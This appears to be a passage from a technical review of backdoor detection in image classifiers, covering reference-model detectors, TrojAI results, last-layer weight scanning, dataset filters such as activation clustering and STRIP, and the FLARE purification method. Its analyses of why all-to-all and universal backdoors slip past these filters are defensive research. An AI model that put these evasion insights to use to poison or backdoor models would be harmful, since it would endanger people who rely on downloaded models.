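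MNTD depends heavily on the random attacks in the pool. A version trained only on clean models flags any model that looks unusual, so in theory it should suit an unknown attack. It scored 0.971 on all-to-all MNIST models, but only 0.704 on CIFAR-10, and it did no better than guessing on blended single-target triggers on MNIST. Without examples of backdoored models, it could not reliably tell which differences from clean models indicated a backdoor.

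The defender's models can be much less accurate than the one she tests. Xu and colleagues gave the defender 2% of the training data and the attacker a separate half. On CIFAR-10, the defender's clean models averaged 39% accuracy and the attacker's 61%, so the defender has a reason to test the attacker's model instead of simply using one of her own. Her data also need not match the attacker's exactly. With ten hand-picked classes from Tiny-ImageNet in place of CIFAR-10 data, the AUROC was 0.834 for patches and 0.938 for blends.

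Detection was less reliable on network designs that were not used in training. The researchers tested this on ImageNet pictures from only two classes, dogs and cats. They trained on five designs and tested on a sixth, and the AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. The pool had only 64 models per design, so a larger pool might improve the results. Each figure is based on only 16 clean and 16 backdoored models, which makes differences between the designs hard to interpret.

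### What the TrojAI competition rounds tested

Kolouri, Xu and their colleagues built both the detectors and the test models. The TrojAI programme separated the two jobs. For each round, its evaluators released labelled training models and kept the test models on the servers of NIST, the US standards institute. Teams could submit their detectors as software at most about twice a day. Reese and colleagues note that a team could gradually tune its detector to the test set by resubmitting, so the evaluators kept another hidden set to check for this.

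Over the programme, the evaluators built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, for language, cybersecurity and other tasks as well as images. The number of training models supplied per round fell over time, from 1,000 or more in each image classification round of 2020 to 288 in the round of September 2022. In some later rounds, teams received only one clean and one backdoored model. Reese and colleagues explain that the aim was to encourage detectors that need little calibration, because a real defender may have few examples.

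The image rounds included many kinds of trigger. Some were coloured polygons that worked only on one class, in one position or in one colour. Others were filters that changed the colours of the whole picture. The evaluators also put triggers on pictures where they were meant to have no effect, so that a model could not simply learn to recognise the polygon.

The choice of targets was much narrower. A trigger sent either one class or all classes to a single target. A model could contain up to four triggers, and in some models two triggers sent the same source class to different targets. Reese and colleagues say that a class could have more than two targets, but they don't mention an all-to-all or universal backdoor when describing the image triggers.

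In their final report, Reese and colleagues describe two main strategies for detecting backdoors, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis often involves training a classifier on statistics of the weights. It was fast and worked best on small models with a reference set, but was much less effective on large, complex ones. They consider trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially on larger models.

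That verdict does not show which approach is better against universal backdoors. Each model had at most four triggers, so trigger inversion could usually use most classes as clean comparisons. Comparing the recovered triggers with those from the training models would avoid the need for clean classes, but this would need testing on models with a trigger for every class.

False alarms were a persistent problem in the programme. A clean model can look backdoored if it often confuses two classes or is vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. The evaluators therefore made their models as accurate and as resistant to such perturbations as they reasonably could, but a defender has no such control over the models she receives. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-1K misclassifies almost a third of its clean test images, and a detector could mistake these ordinary errors for signs of a backdoor. Still,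 poor accuracy does not always prevent detection. In the litmus study, the patterns achieved an AUROC of 0.94 on Tiny-ImageNet models that were only 45% accurate.

### Inspecting only the last layer

*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, May 2026) presents DFBScanner, a detector that uses no test images and examines only the weights of the model's last layer.

Let $w_i$ and $b_i$ be the last layer's weights and constant for class $i$, so that a picture with latent representation $f(x)$ gets the score $w_i\cdot f(x)+b_i$. Suppose that a trigger shifts the latent representation by $\delta$. For the target $t$ to beat every other class $j$ by a margin $\Delta$, the weights must satisfy

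$$(w_t-w_j)\cdot f(x)+(w_t-w_j)\cdot\delta+(b_t-b_j)\ \geq\ \Delta$$

When $j$ is the picture's true class, the clean picture pulls the sum towards $j$. Training has to compensate by aligning $w_t$ with the shift $\delta$ or by raising $b_t$, and either change can leave unusual values in the last layer.

DFBScanner looks for these traces with up to 62 indicators, such as the average weight of a class, the length of its weight list and the size of its constant. It combines them into one score per class, then compares the list of scores $s$ with the average list $\bar{s}$ from clean models. The measure is cosine similarity:

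$$\mathrm{sim}(s,\bar{s})=\frac{\sum_i s_i\bar{s}_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i \bar{s}_i^2}}$$

DFBScanner reports a backdoor if the similarity is below a threshold. Yu and colleagues chose the indicators and thresholds using 160 clean and 864 backdoored models.

On 4,320 backdoored models with a single target and 382 clean models, DFBScanner had a true positive rate of 97.2% and a false positive rate of 4.2%. The abstract gives a false positive rate of 0.95%, which comes from a smaller test with 210 clean models. The difference matters to a website that hosts many models. If ten out of 10,000 hosted models had backdoors, a false positive rate of 4.2% would mean about 420 false alarms.

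The detector worked almost as well when the researchers set it up with a random half of the attacks instead of all of them. Its true positive rate fell from 98.6% to 96.8% on Tiny-ImageNet and from 91.2% to 88.2% on CIFAR-10.

DFBScanner also flagged all 120 all-to-all models in the study, which covered ten attacks and six network designs on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. This is surprising because an all-to-all attack need not change the last layer much. As in the linear argument for MM-BD, a single shift $\delta$ cannot push every class to the next one, so the earlier layers must carry out part of the attack. Yu and colleagues' explanation is that an all-to-all attack leaves anomalies in the weights of every class.

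However, anomalies in every class do not guarantee a low similarity. In a model with four classes and a clean average score of 0.5 for each, a backdoor that raises one score to 0.9 lowers the cosine similarity from 1 to 0.96. If it raises all four to 0.9, the similarity stays at 1, because multiplying every score by the same amount does not affect it. The backdoors in the 120 all-to-all models must have changed some classes' scores more than others. A universal backdoor might do the same, since networks learn some triggers better than others, but the study did not include one.

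Yu and colleagues also describe a method that needs no reference models. A defender who has downloaded many models for the same task can compare them and look for outliers. In tests with three backdoored models per network design among the clean ones, this method found 17 of 18 backdoored models on CIFAR-10 and 11 of 12 on Tiny-ImageNet, with no false alarms. It assumes that most of the models are clean, which can still hold when the backdoors are universal. A universal backdoor does break Neural Cleanse's assumption that most of the classes within a model are clean.

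The same benchmark adds to the doubts about BARBIE, which caught 88% of the backdoored models but also flagged 59% of the clean ones. Yu and colleagues suspect that their clean models, trained from different random starting weights, varied too much for BARBIE's limits. They mention litmus patterns in their review of earlier work but did not include them among the seven detectors they compared.

### What a pool of ImageNet models would cost

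For small tasks, training a pool of models takes a modest amount of time. Xu and colleagues needed about 12 seconds to train each MNIST model and 125 seconds for the detector, or 14 hours in total on one graphics processor (GPU). Testing a model then took 2.6 milliseconds, against 57 seconds for Neural Cleanse. At those speeds, the pool saves time only after testing about 860 models. A smaller pool saves time sooner, and 128 clean and 128 backdoored models already gave good results.

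None of these studies trained a pool on all thousand classes of ImageNet-1K, so the cost can only be a rough estimate. Suppose that training one ResNet-18 takes ten hours on a GPU that rents for two dollars an hour:

| Models in the pool | GPU-hours | Rent | Time on 64 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2,560 | $5,000 | 2 days |
| 2,000 | 20,000 | $40,000 | 13 days |
| 4,096 | 40,960 | $82,000 | 27 days |

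A large company could afford any of these, but few people who download a free model could. Larger networks would cost more to train, and the defender might need a separate pool for each family of designs. One organisation could train a pool and publish it so that others needn't train their own, as the TrojAI evaluators did with their training models.

The pool of 256 models may be too small for a thousand classes. Ten litmus patterns would produce 10,000 scores per model, and a classifier with 10,000 weights could easily memorise the pool. There may already be a sign of this on Tiny-ImageNet, where ten patterns, which give 2,000 scores, did slightly worse than five. Averaging the scores over the patterns would reduce the classifier's inputs to 1,000.

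The defender could build the pool with less compute by fine-tuning copies of one public model, planting a different backdoor in each. But Reese and colleagues found that models made this way have very similar weights, which makes backdoors easier to detect by weight analysis. A detector trained on such copies might fail on a model the attacker trained from scratch.

Training on less data, as MNTD does, would leave too few poisoned pictures to cover a thousand target classes. Two per cent of ImageNet-1K is about 25,600 pictures, or 26 per class, and at a poisoning rate of 0.16% only 41 pictures in total would carry a trigger. Poisoning two pictures per class would require a rate of about 8%. The models in the pool would then have learned the backdoor from a much larger share of poisoned data than the model under test, and nobody has measured whether a detector trained on them would recognise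 a backdoor learned at the lower rate.

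## Why filters built for one target class miss multi-target poison

A defender who has the training set can look for poisoned images without a pool of reference models. She trains a first model on the suspect data, uses it to score every training image, discards those with suspicious scores and trains the final model on the rest. Most of these filters look for one of four signs: poisoned images form their own cluster in the last hidden layer, the model learns them unusually fast, a small region of the image determines the model's prediction, or the prediction survives a disturbance that would change it for a clean image. In tests by Hou and colleagues, several such filters caught nearly all the poison in a simple all-to-one attack but hardly any in the all-to-all version of the same attack.

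### Two clusters under one label

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from the fact that a backdoored network can give two pictures the same label for different reasons. It labels a clean 4 as a 4 because it recognises the features of a 4. It labels a 3 with the trigger as a 4 because it recognises the features of a 3 together with the trigger. The two pictures should therefore produce different values in the last hidden layer. The method has four steps:

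1. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and records the last hidden layer's values for every training image.
2. She groups the images by label and compresses each image's values to about ten numbers.
3. Within each label, an algorithm called k-means splits the images into two clusters, so that each image lies close to the average of its own cluster.
4. She decides whether either cluster is poisoned.

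The last step is necessary because k-means always returns two clusters, even when every image is clean. Chen and colleagues offer three rules for this step, the quickest of which compares the sizes of the clusters. In their tests, clean classes split roughly in half, or 70 to 30 at worst, while a class with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15. A second rule uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data, but the scores of clean and poisoned classes overlapped slightly.

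In the most reliable but slowest rule, the defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the images she left out. She counts the images that get their dataset label ($l$) and those that get the most common other label ($p$), and treats the cluster as poisoned if $l/p$ is below 1. For the poisoned images labelled 0 in MNIST, the new network classified 90% as 9s, their true class, and 1% as 0s, so the ratio was about 0.01. The ratio for a cluster of clean 0s was 15.

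This method has worked on an all-to-all backdoor. The MNIST attack in the study poisoned 10% of the data, moving each poisoned digit's label up by one. The clusters separated clean from poisoned images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% when clustering raw pixels. The researchers also merged the 7s, 8s and 9s into a single class to check whether k-means would split it by digit rather than by poisoning, and accuracy stayed at 99.9%. But the method can fail on harder pictures and subtler triggers. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), it separates the images poorly when the trigger on CIFAR-10 is a single pixel.

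### Outliers along one direction

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use the same kind of difference without forming clusters. For each label, they compute the average latent representation $\bar{R}$ and the direction $v$ along which the images vary most. If the poisoned images lie far from the clean ones, they stretch the data towards themselves, and $v$ points roughly at them. Each image $x_i$ gets the outlier score

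$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar{R})\cdot v\big)^2$$

The filter discards the highest-scoring images under each label. It discards 1.5 times the maximum number of poisoned images the defender expects under that label.

On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000, always with one source class and one target class. In most runs, no more than ten poisoned images remained after filtering, and the retrained networks misclassified images with the trigger about as rarely as networks trained on clean data did. The filter's worst result in their main table, where it missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, was on the backdoor that the first network had learned least well. Such a filter relies on the first network learning the backdoor thoroughly.

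It also relies on each label having enough poison. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the images under one label, $\sigma$ the largest standard deviation of the clean or poisoned group in any direction, and $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ the averages of the clean and poisoned images. Tran and colleagues prove that the outlier scores separate the two groups if

$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

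The required distance grows as the poisoned share shrinks. A rough calculation gives a similar result for k-means, which splits the data to minimise the mean squared distance to the cluster averages. Separating the poison at distance $d$ reduces this by $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2$, while cutting a normally distributed clean class in half reduces it by about $0.64\sigma^2$. The poison therefore gets its own cluster only if the first reduction is larger.

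| Poisoned share of a label | Distance for k-means | Distance that guarantees spectral separation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7σ | 7.7σ |
| 1% | 8σ | 24σ |
| 0.15% (2 images in 1,300) | 20σ | 62σ |

The last row corresponds to a universal attack on ImageNet-1K with 2,000 poisoned images. The spectral condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the filter may work at shorter distances. Still, two images must lie extremely far from the rest of their class before either method can be expected to isolate them. Lin and colleagues plotted the later-layer features of clean images and images with IU's faint universal triggers, and the two groups largely overlapped. The plot reduces many dimensions to two and could hide a real gap, but it shows no sign of such distances.

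SPECTRE, a later filter based on robust statistics, misses poison spread over many labels for a simpler reason. Schneider and colleagues point out that it is designed to remove images from only one class. Even if it worked perfectly, it would find two of the 2,000 poisoned images in ImageNet-1K, or 0.1%. The spectral signatures filter runs on every label, but descriptions of it still focus on the single-target case. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), for example, explains it in terms of one target label the attacker chose.

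### Images that the network learns too fast

In an all-to-one attack, the network can learn one short rule that fits every poisoned image, such as "if the bright pixel is there, answer 7". Learning to recognise a 7 takes longer, so during the first few passes through the data the loss on poisoned images drops almost to zero while the loss on clean ones stays high. With the usual loss, $-\ln p$, an image has a loss of 0.05 if the network gives its label a probability of 0.95, and a loss of 1.2 if the probability is 0.3.

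Loss-based isolation sets aside the images whose loss falls fastest. Hou and colleagues describe two methods that do this during the first five passes over the training data. Both use local gradient ascent, which pushes some losses back up so that the fastest-falling ones stand out more.

To test the assumption, Hou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 data and measured clean accuracy and attack success over the first ten epochs. They used BadNets, the patch attack by Gu and colleagues, and WaNet, which warps the picture slightly. The all-to-one versions of both attacks quickly approached 100% success, while success in the all-to-all versions stayed below clean accuracy throughout. This is expected, because a network must learn to recognise class 3 before it can label triggered images of class 3 as class 4.

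Untargeted attacks had almost no success in these early passes. The network still gave triggered pictures their true labels, so its loss on the false, random labels must have been high. Because those labels were drawn at random from ten, even a network that recognised the trigger could do no better, without memorising individual images, than give each label a probability of 0.1, for a loss of $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. Loss-based isolation flags images with low loss, so it would rank untargeted poison among the least suspicious.

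Universal backdoors may also escape this filter. On ImageNet-1K, the network learned the coded patches only gradually and the random ones very late, so a filter based on the first five passes would have little evidence of the poison. Telltale, a 2025 method that Hou and colleagues mention, instead tracks each image's loss throughout training and clusters the curves. It could in principle detect poison that the network learns late, but its designers concentrated on all-to-one attacks and attacks with correct labels.

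### Small regions that decide the label

Some filters check which part of a picture the network used. Grad-CAM, a standard tool, produces a heat map of the regions that contributed most to a prediction. SentiNet, a method from 2020, uses it to look for small, concentrated regions, since a backdoored network can base its prediction solely on a trigger such as a yellow square in the corner. A related method searches for the smallest part of the picture that still produces the prediction, and flags the picture if that part is abnormally small.

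Hou and colleagues summed the values in each picture's heat map to measure how much of the picture the network relied on. With the all-to-one BadNets trigger, the total was much smaller for a poisoned picture than for its clean original, and the heat map centred on the trigger. With the all-to-all and untargeted versions, the heat map centred on the object instead and the totals were higher than for clean pictures, so the filter had no small region to find.

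A universal patch might be easier to spot this way than an all-to-all patch, since it is small and determines the label by itself. The blended and IU triggers cover the whole image, so there is no reason to expect a small region that determines the label.

### Labels that survive a disturbance

If the trigger alone determines the label, a defender can damage the rest of the picture without changing the prediction. STRIP does this by superimposing other images, and SCALE-UP does it by multiplying the pixel values. Suppose SCALE-UP brightens a clean picture of a bird and a picture with a white trigger patch in steps. Pixel values cannot go above 255, so pale areas of the bird merge into white and the predicted label may change. The white patch stays white. SCALE-UP flags the second picture if its label stays the same in nearly all the brighter copies.

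MSPC refines SCALE-UP by learning a mask that selects which pixels to amplify. IBD-PSC scales up weights in the network instead of pixels. Confusion Training makes the network unlearn the connections between real features and their labels, then treats images whose labels the network can still reproduce as probably poisoned. Both IBD-PSC and Confusion Training require extra images that the defender knows are clean.

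An all-to-all backdoor depends on the network recognising the image's original class, so damaging the rest of the picture also disrupts the backdoor. If the network no longer recognises a triggered 3 as a 3, the trigger no longer leads it to answer 4. Hou and colleagues measured how far the network's confidence in its original answer fell when they disturbed the pixels or the weights. For the all-to-one BadNets attack, the fall was very different for clean and poisoned images. For the all-to-all and untargeted versions, confidence collapsed for both, leaving little difference for a filter to use.

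### One assumption behind four signals

Hou and colleagues conclude that all these filters presume the same thing: the link from trigger to label is easier for the network to learn than the real features of the classes. All-to-all and untargeted attacks break that assumption. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for BadNets, with 10% of the images poisoned. Each cell shows the share of poisoned images caught, followed by the share of clean images wrongly flagged:

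| Filter | All-to-one | All-to-all | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 99.54% / 0.00% | 0.04% / 10.02% | 0.66% / 9.94% |
| SCALE-UP | 100% / 19.44% | 20.38% / 19.89% | 7.60% / 22.99% |
| MSPC | 99.06% / 13.14% | 11.74% / 16.77% | 9.42% / 10.46% |
| IBD-PSC | 100% / 5.65% | 7.56% / 5.82% | 7.12% / 7.29% |
| Confusion Training | 100% / 6.74% | 4.14% / 2.64% | 0.06% / 0.01% |

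On all-to-all attacks, SCALE-UP did about as well as discarding a fifth of the dataset at random. It flagged 20.38% of poisoned images, the highest rate among the filters, but it flagged clean images at almost the same rate. IBD-PSC and Confusion Training did only slightly better than chance.

The filters failed less badly against some other triggers. When every picture had its own trigger, IBD-PSC caught 35% of the all-to-all poison and wrongly flagged only 0.66% of the clean images, so most of what it flagged was poison. But the backdoor still worked 86% of the time after retraining on the filtered data, compared with 91% without a filter. For BadNets, the methods in the table lowered all-to-all attack success from 83.4% to between 61.9% and 78.2%.

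Activation clustering did far worse than chance, which a lack of separation does not explain. With 5,000 poisoned and 45,000 clean images, its figures mean that it discarded about 4,500 clean images and two poisoned ones. Each class has about 4,500 clean images, and the retrained network's clean accuracy was ten percentage points lower than the unfiltered network's. These results are consistent with the filter discarding almost all the clean images of one class. The false positive rate was also within 0.04 percentage points of 10% in the other six all-to-all attacks. If this reading is right, k-means did separate clean from poisoned images in that class, but the filter discarded the wrong cluster. A better rule for choosing the cluster might have partly fixed this.

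Hou and colleagues explain the failure differently. They plotted the representations of 2,000 images layer by layer and found that all-to-all BadNets poison was separate from the clean images in some shallow and middle layers but mixed with them in deeper ones. Their filter, FLARE, therefore uses all the hidden layers. However, the plots show all ten classes together, while activation clustering examines one label at a time, so a gap within a class could be hard to see in the plots.

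Together with the success on MNIST, this suggests that the diagnosis fits activation clustering less well than it fits the other methods. Chen and colleagues expected the network to use the source class's features as well as the trigger. Their method requires the two groups to remain distinct in the last hidden layer, but it doesn't require the trigger to dominate. Whether the groups remain distinct may depend on the dataset, the network and the trigger.

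These filters can also miss poison that has only one target class. Activation clustering caught none of the poison in an all-to-one attack with a blended trigger on CIFAR-10, and none in the all-to-one BadNets attack on Tiny-ImageNet. SCALE-UP did no better than chance against all-to-one WaNet, catching 26% of the poison while flagging 31% of the clean images. Abbasi and colleagues consider activation and spectral filters effective against many patch attacks with false labels, but these results show that a filter's success depends heavily on the kind of trigger.

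For all-to-all attacks, the CIFAR-10 tests are better evidence of how well the filters work than the Tiny-ImageNet tests. The BadNets backdoor succeeded 83.4% of the time on CIFAR-10, but only 22.9% of the time on Tiny-ImageNet, even without a defence. The filters did even worse on Tiny-ImageNet, where IBD-PSC caught 0.15% of the poison and Confusion Training 0.71%, but the network had barely learned the backdoor, so a filter that looks for its effects had little to find.

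### When almost everything the filter flags is clean

A universal trigger determines the label on its own, so the argument against perturbation filters applies to it less directly. STRIP detects some of the poison. In tests by Schneider and colleagues, its AUROC was 0.879 for coded patches and 0.687 for blended triggers. At a 10% false positive rate, it detected 61% of the coded patches and 32% of the blended triggers.

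On a dataset like ImageNet-1K, those rates are far less useful than they look, because so few of the images are poisoned. The table applies the patch figures to two datasets:

| | CIFAR-10, 10% poisoned | ImageNet-1K, 0.16% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Clean images | 45,000 | about 1,280,000 |
| Poisoned images caught (61%) | 3,050 | 1,220 |
| Clean images flagged (10%) | 4,500 | about 128,000 |
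| Share of flagged images that are poisoned | 40% | 0.9% |

STRIP is equally accurate in both columns. On CIFAR-10, two in five flagged images are poisoned, so a reviewer would soon notice the trigger. On ImageNet-1K, the reviewer would have to look at about 106 flagged images to find each poisoned one. For half of the flagged ImageNet-1K images to be poisoned, STRIP would need a false positive rate below 0.1% while still catching 61% of the poison.

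A defender could delete all 129,000 flagged images without inspecting them. Losing a tenth of the clean data might be acceptable, but 780 poisoned images would remain. Schneider and colleagues' main results don't go below 2,000 poisoned images, so it is unclear whether 780 would be enough to plant the backdoor. But if the attacker started with 5,000, about 1,950 would remain, and 2,000 gave a success rate of 80.1%. This comparison assumes that the remaining images are as effective as the ones STRIP caught. Schneider and colleagues also do not state how much poison the tested models were trained on, so the 61% detection rate may not hold at every poisoning rate.

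For the blended version, 2,000 poisoned images were too few to create a working backdoor, so the attack with 8,000 is the fairer example. STRIP would catch 2,560 of the poisoned images and miss 5,440, and about 2% of the images it flagged would be poisoned.

### An AUROC below one half

Lin and colleagues ran three of these filters on ImageNet-1K models that contained IU:

| Poisoning rate | STRIP | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC |
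|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| 0.39% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 0.62% | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

They treat low AUROC values as a sign that the attack is hard to detect, and describe it as undetectable by IBD-PSC at the lowest poisoning rate. This is a misreading, because guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a value of 0.27 means the clean image gets the higher score in 73% of pairs. A defender who flagged the lowest scores instead would have an AUROC of 0.73, nearly as good as the 0.75 that IBD-PSC achieved at the middle rate. Reversing STRIP in the same way at the lowest rate would give 0.69, about the same as its result for the blended triggers. Only SCALE-UP, at 0.44 to 0.46, is close to guessing.

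The reversal means that triggered images were more sensitive to the disturbance than clean ones. One possible reason is that IU's triggers are faint noise, which a superimposed picture can easily mask. The network's prediction then changes, while a clean picture of a large, distinctive object may keep its label.

A reversed signal is hard to use because the defender has to know its direction in advance. For IBD-PSC, the direction changed between poisoning rates of 0.16% and 0.39%, and the defender does not know the rate. She could flag both unusually high and unusually low scores, but at the same thresholds she would get the false alarms from both ends. She could also plant her own trigger in a copy of the dataset and see which way the scores move, but that would help only if her trigger behaved like the attacker's.

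Lin and colleagues also report F1 scores of 0.02 to 0.13. F1 is the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and the share of flagged images that are poisoned, so it depends heavily on how rare the poison is. In the ImageNet-1K example above, STRIP's F1 for the coded patches would be about 0.02, despite an AUROC of 0.879. A low F1 therefore means that most of the filter's flags are false alarms for that mix of images, but changing the threshold or direction might still recover a usable signal.

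## Purification that uses all layers, trusted images or image restoration

Hou and colleagues designed the FLARE filter to avoid these failures. It combines evidence from every hidden layer and clusters the whole training set at once instead of one label at a time. In an all-to-all attack that poisons a tenth of CIFAR-10, clustering the whole set keeps the 5,000 poisoned images together instead of dividing them into ten groups of 500.

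### How FLARE works

The defender first trains a network on the suspect data. Each filter in the network produces a feature map, a grid of values that shows how strongly the filter responds at each position in the picture. The method then has five steps:

1. It puts all the feature maps on a comparable scale.
2. It takes the most abnormal value from each map.
3. It joins these values across all layers into one long list per image and compresses the lists.
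4. It drops the last layers, one at a time, until the clean images of different classes merge into one cluster.
5. It splits the whole dataset into two clusters and treats the more stable one as poisoned.

The first step uses batch normalisation, a standard component that records a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each feature map during training. FLARE replaces every value $a$ in the map with the height of the matching normal curve:

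$$\hat{a} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\exp\left(-\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

If a map has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, a value of 2 becomes 0.40, while 5 and −1 both become 0.004. Unusually large and unusually small values therefore both become close to zero, and the minimum of the transformed map corresponds to the most abnormal value, wherever it is in the picture.

FLARE needs the fourth step because the last layers of a network separate the classes. With those layers included, each clean class can form a compact cluster that looks like poisoned images. FLARE drops one layer, clusters the images again and checks whether the larger of the two main clusters stays together. In one test by Hou and colleagues, leaving out this step raised the false positive rate from 0.00% to 20.15%.

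To measure how well a cluster holds together, FLARE uses a clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN, which gradually raises the density that it requires of a cluster. The density level is $\lambda = 1/d$, where $d$ is the distance within which an image must have a set number of neighbours. As $\lambda$ rises, loose clusters break up. The stability of a cluster $C$ is

$$\kappa^C = \lambda_e^C - \lambda_s^C$$

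where $\lambda_s^C$ is the level at which the cluster first appears and $\lambda_e^C$ the level just before it divides. Suppose two clusters both appear at a distance of 2, so $\lambda_s = 0.5$. The clean one divides at a distance of 1 ($\lambda_e = 1$) and the poisoned one at 0.25 ($\lambda_e = 4$). Their stabilities are 0.5 and 3.5, and FLARE flags the second.

HDBSCAN normally scores a cluster by adding up a contribution from every image in it, which favours large clusters. In this example, if all 45,000 clean and 5,000 poisoned images stayed in their clusters until those clusters divided, the clean cluster would score 22,500 and the poisoned one 17,500. The new definition does not depend on size, so a small cluster can score higher than a large one if it is compact.

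### Results on poisoned and clean datasets

The 22 attacks combine eight kinds of trigger with up to three ways of choosing labels. All of them poison 10% of the training data. The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates on a ResNet-18, with the worst false positive rate:

| Dataset | Attack | Poison detected | Highest false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | All-to-one (8 triggers) | 98.14% to 100% | 0.02% |
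| CIFAR-10 | All-to-all (7) | 95.76% to 100% | 0.27% |
| CIFAR-10 | Untargeted (7) | 80.52% to 100% | 0.10% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | All-to-one (4) | 93.68% to 100% | 0.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | All-to-all (3) | 99.57% to 100% | 0.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Untargeted (3) | 100% | 0.0% |

WaNet, which warps the picture slightly, was the hardest trigger to detect in all three CIFAR-10 rows. The 80.52% is for its untargeted version, and the figure for every other untargeted attack on CIFAR-10 was at least 97.94%.

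FLARE found all the poisoned images in the all-to-all patch attack on Tiny-ImageNet, even though the network had barely learned the backdoor. This suggests that FLARE partly detects the trigger's appearance, which produces extreme values in some filters whether or not the network has connected the trigger to a label.

FLARE always splits the data in two, so it can discard images even when none are poisoned. It flagged 0.01% of the clean CIFAR-10 data, or about five images, and 2.89% of clean Tiny-ImageNet, or about 2,900. Losing 3% of the data is tolerable, but the result shows that a flagged cluster is not proof of an attack.

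FLARE's false positive rate depends on the stability threshold and the network architecture. The threshold, used in the fourth step, is 0.02 by default, and values from 0.01 to 0.03 worked well on five attacks. At 0.05, FLARE still found every poisoned image in the all-to-all patch attack but also flagged 40.67% of the clean images. With VGG-19 in place of ResNet-18, it flagged 9.86% of the clean images in an untargeted attack. A defender who doesn't know the attack has no poisoned examples for tuning the threshold on a new dataset.

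The method is cheap on small datasets. Training the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 1,365 seconds, and extracting and clustering the values took another 180.

### Why some triggers still work after retraining

Detection rates matter less than what the final model does. Hou and colleagues removed the flagged images and trained again from scratch. They also measured how often each trigger "succeeds" on a model trained only on clean data, which is the right baseline for the result:

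| CIFAR-10 attack | Clean model | No defence | After FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-all, patch | 0.48% | 83.40% | 0.80% |
| All-to-all, blend | 8.09% | 85.20% | 7.25% |
| All-to-all, ISSBA | 0.53% | 93.15% | 4.27% |
| Untargeted, WaNet | 2.47% | 75.55% | 1.82% |
| Untargeted, blend | 69.55% | 80.82% | 63.59% |
| Untargeted, SIBA | 51.00% | 90.66% | 52.15% |
| All-to-one, SIBA | 25.10% | 98.68% | 23.91% |

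(ISSBA gives every picture its own faint trigger, and SIBA changes only a few pixels.)

The blended untargeted trigger still worked 63.59% of the time, but it worked even more often on a model trained without poisoned data. Any wrong answer counts as a success for an untargeted attack, and laying a second image over a picture can hide enough of the object to cause an error by itself, which no dataset filter can prevent. SIBA's trigger also made a clean model assign a quarter of the pictures to the chosen class, so it seems to act partly as a targeted UAP. The same could be true of IU's triggers, so a test of purification against IU would also need to measure the success rate on a clean model.

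Relative to that baseline, FLARE removed almost all of the effect in every row. The largest remaining excess for an all-to-all attack was 3.7 percentage points, for ISSBA, although FLARE missed only about 15 of the 5,000 poisoned images. It missed about 970 in the untargeted WaNet attack, and the backdoor still failed. A filter can miss some poisoned images if too few remain for the network to learn the rule.

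Deleting poisoned images can reduce clean accuracy when their labels are correct. FLARE caught 100% of the poison in an attack called LC, which poisons only images of the target class, but the retrained model had a clean accuracy of 84.55%, compared with 94.16% for a clean model. This is probably because the poisoned tenth of CIFAR-10 was the entire target class, so deleting all the poison left no images of that class. An attack like FFCBA, which keeps correct labels while targeting all classes, would spread the loss of images over the whole dataset.

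### Would a thousand related triggers form one cluster?

A universal attack on ImageNet-1K differs from these tests in that it poisons about 0.16% of the data instead of 10% and uses about a thousand triggers instead of one. Hou and colleagues also tested three attacks whose triggers vary from image to image (WaNet, ISSBA and IAD), and FLARE found at least 95.76% of the all-to-all poison in each case. But one procedure generated all 5,000 triggered images in each attack, so the images may still have had much in common.

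The work discussed here includes no published result for FLARE on a universal backdoor, so the following is inference. Images with the coded patches would probably form a cluster, because all 2,000 poisoned images have a grid of sharp black and white squares in the same corner. Early-layer filters that respond to edges should produce extreme values on almost any such grid, and FLARE ignores both the label and the position of the extreme value. FLARE also detected a barely learned backdoor on Tiny-ImageNet, which suggests that a shared appearance could be enough.

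In deeper layers, the images would probably spread out again, because the network has to tell their codes apart to choose the right class, and two unrelated codes agree on only about half of their thirty squares. FLARE can drop the late layers, but it does this to bring the clean images together, so the remaining layers may not be the best ones for finding the poison. The case for one cluster is also weaker for the faint blended and IU triggers, and weakest for SFIBA, which gives each class a different block of the picture.

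Even if the poisoned images form a compact cluster, FLARE might select a different one. ImageNet-1K has about 1,300 images per class, so the set of 2,000 poisoned images is not much larger than one ordinary class. Clean photographs that share a plain background could form an equally compact cluster. FLARE makes only one split, so if it selected that cluster, it would discard those photographs and keep all the poisoned images.

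Tests by a rival team give this concern some support. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, ran FLARE on 30 single-target attacks that poisoned between 0.1% and 5% of the data. On average, it detected 41.25% of the poison on CIFAR-10, 52.69% on CIFAR-100 and 33.26% on Tiny-ImageNet. Individual results were close to all-or-nothing, with FLARE finding at least 88% of the poison in 13 of the tests and at most 7% in the other 17.

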